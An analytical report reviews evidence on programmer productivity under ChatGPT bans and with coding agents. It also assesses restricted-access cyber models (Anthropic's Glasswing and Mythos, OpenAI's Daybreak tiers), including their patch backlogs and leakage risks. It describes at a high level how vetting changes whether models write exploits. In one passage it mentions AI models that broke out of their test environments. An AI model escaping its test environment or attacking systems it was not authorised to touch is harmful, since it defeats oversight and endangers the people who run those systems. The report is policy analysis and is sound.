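*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. It covered Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban and the same four days of the week after, stopping before the Easter weekend. For each day, it recorded whether a user had done any productive work, which about 23% had on an average day. The ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 2.1, so there was no clear overall effect. However, the share of Italian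 users who closed an issue (a bug report or request) on a given day fell by about 0.45 points, from a base of 1.4%.

Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, apparently did better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to be active on a given day, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the mistakes 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted the less experienced users.

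The evidence for an increase in activity is weak. Researchers who test many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, and when Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for this, the increase in their main measure of activity was no longer statistically significant. The increase in the acceptance rate remained significant.

The first version of the same study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023), reported a much larger effect, with output falling by around 50% for two working days and then recovering. That figure covered only releases (finished versions of software for people to download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, and the same users' commits and pull requests showed no clear fall. The 2024 version replaced this one, so the 50% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of what programmers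 lost.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) started with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal and followed them for 16 weeks. They added up each user's weekly commits, pull requests and new repositories. During the ban, this total fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries (95% confidence interval about 2% to 11%). The average Italian user performed about six of these actions a week, so the drop was roughly one action every two and a half weeks.

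Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. This evidence is weaker, since the confidence interval just includes no change. Knowledge sharing, which covers reviews, issue reports and discussions, didn't clearly change during the ban. After access returned, it rose to 9.6% above its pre-ban level.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT freed up time to help other people. But Italians had also used ChatGPT before the ban, so getting it back doesn't explain why they would share more than they did then. Only one of the four weeks after the ban showed a clear increase by itself. An unrelated event in Italy could have caused the increase, and the figure is poor evidence of what ChatGPT does for collaboration.

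| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Whether a user did any productive work that day | How many actions a user performed that week |
| All users | No clear change | 6.4% fewer actions |
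| Least experienced group | About 8% more likely to be active | 15.2% fewer actions |

### Why the two studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time, because software takes weeks to plan, write and test and four days might be too short to show a loss. Their own results count against this explanation. They found a loss of 8.7% in the first week of the ban, larger than the average for all four weeks. That week contained the same four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, plus a weekend and Good Friday, so the two studies already conflicted before the longer window could matter.

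The choice of comparison countries doesn't seem to explain it either. Both studies used France for comparison, and Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each of their three countries in turn. Bonabi and colleagues also matched Italians with foreign users who had similar profiles and past activity, which should have made their comparison fairer.

The different outcome measures are a more plausible explanation. A programmer who makes three commits in a day instead of six has lost half their output by the second study's measure but still counts as active in the first. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their findings broadly held when they used counts. The studies may also cover different people. Over 16 weeks, 88,022 users would produce 1.4 million weekly records, but the main estimate by Bonabi and colleagues uses about 299,000.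 If many of the missing weeks are ones in which a user did nothing, their result mainly measures how much active programmers did, rather than whether people worked at all.

The results for beginners are the hardest to reconcile, and the studies' different definitions of a beginner don't explain the conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted the newer half of accounts as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter as novices. In Bonabi and colleagues' study, the middle half also did slightly less during the ban, though the drop was not statistically significant. Including some of them among the novices would shrink the 15.2% loss but not turn it into a gain.

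Both groups of Italians could use the same substitutes, so substitutes can't explain the disagreement, but they do affect what each study measured. Copilot stayed available throughout. Bonabi and colleagues found a loss of 5.2% for projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% for projects in languages it didn't fully support. They take the similarity as evidence that few people switched to Copilot. The difference is small enough to be chance, but switching would produce a difference in the same direction, so some people may well have switched.

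The papers disagree about whether Italians had access to other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians had no comparable chatbot to switch to. They could still disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country.

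Many people in Italy evidently tried to get around the ban. On its first working day, the share of Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points relative to what Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from other countries. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9% over the week. Bonabi and colleagues assumed few people would have a VPN in the first week, so they used that week to check that VPNs hadn't distorted their results, but the search data make this a weak check. If VPN users kept their access, both studies understate the effect of actually losing ChatGPT.

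The 6.4% estimate is the better guide to the volume of work because it uses more weeks of data and measures how much people did. An effect of about that size is also plausible given other evidence. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that linked AI use to a 2.4% increase in commits. The ban's effect on beginners remains unresolved, though the two teams could probably settle it by exchanging data and running each other's analysis. The results apply to a 2023 chatbot that often got code wrong and couldn't test it.

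### Regional blocks

Italy's ban lasted four weeks, but OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, checked whether scientists there used it anyway by looking for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, research papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Researchers asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts that scientists had written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions by their vocabulary. The classifier averaged the probabilities from four standard statistical methods and labelled an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted when the average exceeded 50%. It did better than two commercial detectors, including on a set of papers whose authors had declared that they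 used AI.

By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 12.6% of abstracts overall. It flagged 22.3% of those from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access.

The paper's summary reports that use was "7.7% higher" in blocked countries but does not specify whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. It must be in percentage points, because a relative increase of 7.7% on a base of around 12% would be only about one point, while the gap between China and the open countries was eleven points. The paper's regressions, which adjust for research field and month, give a gap of 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in a collection that is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science.

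The classifier also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, when almost nobody could have been using such a tool. These false alarms were no more common in blocked countries overall, so they don't explain the gap. The comparison for the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major rivals, can't show whether the block worked. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between blocked and open countries in that period, but the classifier flagged hardly more abstracts than it had before the launch, so there was almost no use to detect in either group.

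The larger gap in later months doesn't mean that prohibition increases use, because scientists who write in a second language have more reason to ask for help with their English, and over 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI blocked access. Demand could still differ between, say, China and Japan. The study covers no period when China had access, so it can't show how much more Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without the block.

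The study shows that people in blocked countries still used ChatGPT a great deal. They could buy ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers, or connect through someone else's server. Scientists may be unusually good at finding workarounds. OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024, after the period the study covers. The classifier also can't show whether people used ChatGPT for programming as well as for polishing abstracts.

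### What agents add

An agent can do more of a programmer's job than the 2023 chatbot could. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the effects of Microsoft giving its engineers Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. The engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and built-in agent, so the study measures what the new agents added beyond those tools.

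The engineers chose whether to use the agents, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied active engineers who were using an agent in the second week of January. To predict how many pull requests this group would have merged without agents, the researchers used the output of engineers who never tried one and how the two groups' output had compared over the previous 15 months. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain was still about 20% in March and April.

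To test the method, the researchers pretended that the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found no effect for that date, so the adopters hadn't already been pulling ahead. The test can't rule out that adopters happened to start busier projects in January. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

A second analysis compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. This is weaker evidence that agents caused the increase, because people probably use them more often when they have a lot of code to write. Copilot CLI was associated with a gain of 25% and Claude Code with 11%. Microsoft had given Claude Code mainly to particular divisions, so the difference may be due more to those divisions' work than to the tools.

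Engineers also did not always try an agent when they had permission to use one. The odds that an engineer would try one were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues in their wider team had recently used Copilot CLI as if none had. A company that gives everyone access may therefore see total output rise by much less than 24%, at least at first.

Results from open-source projects are less favourable. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used difference-in-differences to follow projects that adopted agents at different times, mostly in mid-2025. Commits rose by 36% in the 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, but by only 3% in the 117 that already used AI code editors.

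This suggests that earlier AI tools had already delivered much of the gain, just as an attacker with a good substitute gains little from one more model. The result seems to conflict with the one from Microsoft, where engineers also had earlier tools, but the 3% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that makes it compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The two studies also differ. The Microsoft agents were newer, and the Microsoft study followed individuals who had decided that an agent was worth using, while a project's total output also depends on whether its maintainers can keep up with reviewing.

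Developers also had to learn which tasks to give an agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers planned the work first and checked everything the agent produced. They considered agents suitable for simple, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so they are probably now suitable for more complex work.

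| Form of access | Evidence | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Randomised trial, one small task | 55.8% faster |
| Autocomplete | Randomised field experiments, 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks |
| Chat | Italian ban, 2023 | Between no clear change and a 6.4% loss when access ended |
| AI tools of early 2025 | METR's first randomised trial | Tasks took 19% longer |
| AI tools of late 2025 | METR's second randomised trial | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, probably an underestimate |
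| Agents, mostly 2025 | Open-source projects | 36% more commits, or 3% where AI editors came first |
| Agents, early 2026 | Adopters at Microsoft | 24% more merged pull requests |

The table doesn't prove that agents are better than autocomplete, because no row compares the two on the same people and tasks. A trial that randomly assigned programmers to one of the three forms would be far more informative, but the researchers would have to pay them enough to stick with it.

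### Code quality and security

A programmer who merges more code may also merge more mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues ran an automatic checker on the projects in their study and found that warnings about possible faults rose by about 18% after projects adopted agents. A score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 35% in projects new to AI and 43% in the others. They adjusted for each project's size, so more code alone doesn't explain the increases.

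The evidence is stronger for the projects new to AI. In the others, the rise in warnings wasn't statistically significant, and complexity had begun to rise two months before they started using agents, so some of them may have become more complex for other reasons. But these projects gained almost no speed, so if the agents did cause the extra complexity, the maintainers got little in return.

Company records show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that the firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers produced more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. There was no randomly chosen group without AI, so other changes at these companies may have contributed to the increases.

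If a team merges more pull requests and each is more likely to cause an incident, the two increases multiply. For example, a team that merges 24% more pull requests, each 10% more likely to cause an incident, has 36% more incidents (1.24 × 1.10 = 1.36). The 10% is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why a study that only counts merged code can miss much of the harm.

None of these studies counted the flaws that an attacker could exploit. A warning from an automatic checker may only point to untidy code, and an incident may be an ordinary crash. To measure the effect on security, researchers would have to assign AI access at random and then have specialists, or an AI model, try to break into the finished software. They would also need to let some programmers use AI to check their code, because AI can help programmers find flaws as well as introduce them.

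### What a ban would cost now

If losing an agent reversed the gain at Microsoft, an engineer who had merged 124 pull requests would go back to 100, a fall of about 19%. The real loss could be smaller, because the engineer could return to autocomplete and chat. It could also be larger for someone who had let their skills lapse or had come to rely on an agent to understand a project. In the four weeks after Italy restored ChatGPT, novices' output was still about 8.5% below its earlier level, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

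Beginners would probably lose the most if denied access to AI. They gained more than others in the early Copilot trials, and they account for most of the loss that Bonabi and colleagues found. The contrary result from Kreitmeir and Raschky came from a chatbot whose mistakes beginners couldn't easily spot, and an agent that tests its own code may catch many of those mistakes. Experienced people can also lose, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that both junior engineers and senior managers at Microsoft gained more than engineers in the middle.

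How hard a ban is to evade depends largely on who imposes it. People at home can get around a national ban by paying for a VPN or a foreign account. Employees usually can't do this at work, because many organisations forbid such tools on their networks, and an employer can also cancel the licence. Shortly after the Microsoft study ended, the company announced that it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers within about a month and give them Copilot CLI instead. It could enforce that decision much more easily than Italy could enforce its ban.

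A national ban is therefore likely to affect law-abiding companies and their staff most, and people with a strong reason to evade it least. That is a poor result if the aim is to prevent misuse, though even a ban that some people evade may deter casual users. Researchers could use the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to measure the harm of losing access to current models. They could compare programmers who had been using those models with similar programmers who relied on a rival, and count how many of the first group had switched by the end of the first day.

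## Cyber models released only to vetted defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair important software before attackers had a model as good. By November, Mythos Preview and other Claude models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but its maintainers had released fixes for only 629. OpenAI had the same worry about attackers but planned to vet thousands of people instead of choosing a few dozen organisations.

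### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic wrote in its announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that only the most skilled people could still beat Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had no safeguards it trusted to stop the public from misusing the model, and planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first. It also expected other developers, some less careful, to build similar models soon.

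The announcement gave three examples. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

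Anthropic chose those examples, and not every project had the same experience. Mythos produced five reports for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real flaw of low severity. SecurityWeek reported that experts disagreed about whether the model had done badly or curl had few flaws left.

### Who got access, and on what terms

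Project Glasswing began with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Members could use it on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

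In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

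Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted to get in.

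Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. Two hundred members are at most about 0.1% of that number. They cover a much larger share of important code, because a repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it.

### From a suspected flaw to a repair

Glasswing members search their own software, and Anthropic separately uses its models to scan open-source projects. The public figures on repairs come mostly from Anthropic's scanning.

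A scan produces candidates, which are unchecked crashes or suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends some candidates straight to the maintainer without this review, sometimes because the maintainer has asked for unchecked findings. The maintainer writes and releases a fix, called a patch, which users then have to install.

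Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The May column below combines figures from Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), with dashboard figures quoted around that time by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, and by eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

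| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not available | 3,635 |
| Patch released | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

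As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 possible flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. By November, they had checked 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2%. Neither group was a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first. The percentages therefore don't show how many of the roughly 28,000 unchecked and unreported candidates are real.

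The confirmed total also overstates the number of new flaws that need fixing. It includes flaws that others had already reported, and flaws in code that attackers can hardly reach, which the maintainer may reasonably leave unfixed.

Mythos also tended to overrate the severity of its findings. The experts who reviewed the 1,752 flaws rated only 62.4% of them high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers about five months into the project. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

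Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found a discrepancy in Anthropic's records. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the public ledger of individual findings listed only 202 as fixed, so an outsider could trace fewer than half of the claimed repairs.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's accuracy figures because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. This objection is weaker because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawn entry may be a real flaw that somebody else had already reported, or one that Anthropic edited and entered again. Duplicates were still a problem, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

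### Why repair became the bottleneck

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Some of those 4,458 reports are false alarms, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce. But false alarms can't explain most of the gap. If half of the 3,225 unchecked reports were false alarms, removing them would raise the patched share only from 12% to 18%.

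Anthropic's early explanation was that most of the usual 90 days for a repair still remained in May. By November, that period had passed for the older reports, so the explanation no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws among the 1,596 reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. The true figure could be slightly lower because some of the original reports were duplicates.

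Anthropic had also written in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. That average presumably covers only the flaws they had already patched. Because the project was only a few weeks old, the average would leave out flaws that take longer to patch.

Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports before Glasswing began. Several told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report all the flaws that outside reviewers have confirmed.

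Companies that scan their own code can patch vulnerabilities much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In both cases the people who received the findings had the authority, and usually the paid staff, to change the code.

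The 2,100 patches may include easier or less serious flaws, so they don't prove that Opus 4.7 is as useful as Mythos. They do suggest that who receives the findings matters at least as much as which model produces them. A restricted model that finds ten times more flaws gives little extra protection if its users can't repair more than before.

### What slow repair does to a head start

Early access helps only if defenders install protection before attackers get a similar model, the condition in Commey's head-start formula. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges in November, seven months after Glasswing began. At the start of November, seven out of eight flaws reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

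Good performance on a cyber range doesn't prove that Kimi can find the same flaws in source code. But if it can find even some of them, defenders' head start on those flaws ended before they were fixed.

Finding flaws early can also create a danger, because a list of serious unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warned that the project might create a database that becomes "a target in itself". In its public ledger, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each hidden finding, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details once Anthropic publishes them. However, Anthropic, the reviewing firms and the affected projects still hold the full details.

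A released patch can endanger users who are slow to install it, because attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. The dashboard can't show how many users face this risk, since it stops counting when the patch comes out.

The head start may have worked better for Glasswing's own members. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the members had fixed, the most important figure for judging the programme.

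The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this lack of detail in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. His first complaint was a little early, given the usual 90 days, but the November figures largely support it. Anthropic had a good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, but it could have published the number of repaired ones without endangering anyone.

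### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

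Individuals could apply on a website, and companies applied through their OpenAI representative. Individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). OpenAI's filters blocked fewer security requests from approved users.

Access to the most permissive model was much narrower. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse a compiled program without its source code, which helps defenders study malicious software. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, so its promise to avoid picking winners applied mainly to the lower level of access.

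OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named early participants such as Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Several were also Glasswing launch partners, so the two programmes together reached fewer organisations than the sum of their separate totals.

### How the same request fares at different tiers

In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber and showed how its models' answers changed with the user's access. The first request in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) was for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. A defender might need one to check that a fix works. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or refused, and offered harmless help such as a tool to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server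 to test it on.

The second request was to use the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and tested it on a local server. The published request didn't show that the user had permission to test the website, so protection against misuse depended on OpenAI having approved the right person and on any later monitoring.

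OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The two tiers therefore differed mostly in what users were allowed to do, which makes comparing them unusually useful for judging the effect of access.

In August OpenAI renamed its tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests, while Daybreak Red gives them models with special cyber training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits:

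| Model and access | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier cyber model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these advanced requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse them. A security tester who needs help with them therefore gets almost nothing from Blue. But Blue is meant for less risky work, such as analysing malicious software or checking a patch, so this test doesn't measure its main benefit.

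A defender who moves to Red gets a more willing model, but it may be worse at parts of the job. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol did best on a harder exploit test with the standard limit on the number of steps.

### Coverage, speed and leakage

OpenAI's approach could reach far more defenders, because checking an identity document takes much less work than negotiating with each organisation, and a volunteer doesn't need to be prominent enough for Anthropic to notice. But most people OpenAI approved got a model with fewer filters, while every Glasswing member got Anthropic's strongest cyber model. Counting only approved users would therefore overstate how generous OpenAI's programme was.

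Within a month, most Glasswing members had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. OpenAI wrote in April that its free scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects and that Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of high or critical flaws. That is more than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two totals don't show which programme worked better, because "contributed to" may cover repairs that people would have made anyway and OpenAI's tool served developers working on their own code.

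Access can leak through any approved organisation. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year that an outsider takes over one of its accounts. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). With 200, it is 87%. The 1% is invented, and real break-ins may not be independent, but even a carefully chosen group becomes harder to protect completely as it grows. The provider can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, so the speed of detection matters as much as the number of approved accounts.

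A stolen Red account would also be more useful to a thief than a stolen Blue one. On OpenAI's test, the Blue model still refuses 98% of the advanced requests, while the Red model answers 95%. This is a good reason to keep Red small even if Blue becomes very large. From September, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

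An identity check offers less protection against an approved user who breaks the rules. It can confirm that a person is a real security tester, but not that a particular hospital has hired them to attack its network. OpenAI restricts some forms of access where it can't see what customers do. These restrictions help with monitoring, but they can exclude organisations that aren't allowed to let an outside company store their data.

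### What the programmes had become by late 2026

By December, the two programmes looked much more alike. On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
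|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

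An open-source maintainer with a paid personal account can now apply for Mythos 5.2 by showing an identity document and describing their security work. That is a large change from April, when Anthropic chose which organisations got access. Individuals, however skilled, still can't get Red Team Access, so a freelance tester has to work through a firm. A small firm can qualify if it has at least two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old.

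The tiers also require security measures that take time and money. Red Team applicants, for example, need company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. These measures reduce the risk of leakage but favour organisations that already have good security, which often need help least.

Everyone else gets the same model with safeguards on, under the name Fable. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic lists only the Mythos score for its cybersecurity tests, so the published scores don't show how much defensive ability the public version loses. Vetting has also become less tied to one special model. Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, above the 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Once a company's general models reach this level, who may use them without safeguards matters more than who gets a separately named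 restricted model.

Mythos 5.2 also costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview did. Qualifying for the right tier is now a bigger obstacle for a small defender than price.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak users in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, connected this training to a summer in which AI models had broken out of their test environments. An identity check does not stop a model from attacking the wrong system, so a vetted user with good intentions can still cause harm.

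### Critical software first, or more defenders

There is a good argument for starting with critical software. If Anthropic can support only 50 organisations, a flaw in a widely used operating system deserves attention before one in a program with a hundred users. A fix from the software's developer also reaches people who have never heard of Glasswing, including those in countries with no member. Large software companies also have staff to act on the findings, while a small organisation may have nobody to read them.

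This argument works less well for software that few people share. A hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but that doesn't fix weaknesses in the hospital's own booking system or network setup. Glasswing added members in more than 15 countries in June, but most countries still have none. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign company that wants to test its own power grid this way depends on US approval.

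Selective access also affects competition, because a security company with an exceptional model can offer customers something an excluded rival can't match. Axios pointed out that AI companies now help decide who has that advantage. The AI companies also earn money from the customers they approve. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best organization to run large projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would answer part of the complaint without giving everyone the model.

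Both companies now let some security firms build the restricted models into their own products. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would let Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks do this. A small business can then benefit from the models without being vetted itself, but it has to buy from a vetted firm.

Small open-source maintainers have the strongest complaint, but wider access to Mythos would solve only part of their problem, because many already receive more reports than they can handle. Anthropic first committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations, but the scarcest resource soon turned out to be people who could check and repair code. Its later $35 million open-source fund also consists of credits, though these are meant for patching and automating repairs. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion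 for essential services, covering training and technical support as well as subsidised access.

Credits can still help if the model writes good patches, and many Glasswing members use Mythos for that. But a maintainer has to review each patch before accepting it, and for many projects a paid colleague might help more than a better model. The best policy in April would probably have been to keep access to the strongest model narrow while paying for repairs much more widely.

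### What a causal claim would need

The records show that people used these models to find and repair real flaws, but not how much safer anyone became because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access. To measure that, researchers would have to compare vetted access with an alternative, such as immediate public release or the same scanning with a model that was already public.

Mozilla's result comes closest to the second comparison. The 271 flaws it repaired in Firefox 150 with Mythos were over ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla examined both versions, which removes many differences between users, but it may have spent more time or computing on the later search. The result also compares two models, so it can't show whether Mozilla would have been better or worse off if attackers had received Mythos on the same day.

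Some of the flaws would also have been fixed without Glasswing. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. As more people search with capable models, such overlaps will become more common, and a count of any one programme's findings will overstate what it adds.

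Almost all the totals come from the companies that sell the models. Outside firms check many of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic hires them and decides which findings they see. An independent count of patches and installations would be more convincing, especially since Garrity could not reconcile the published records.

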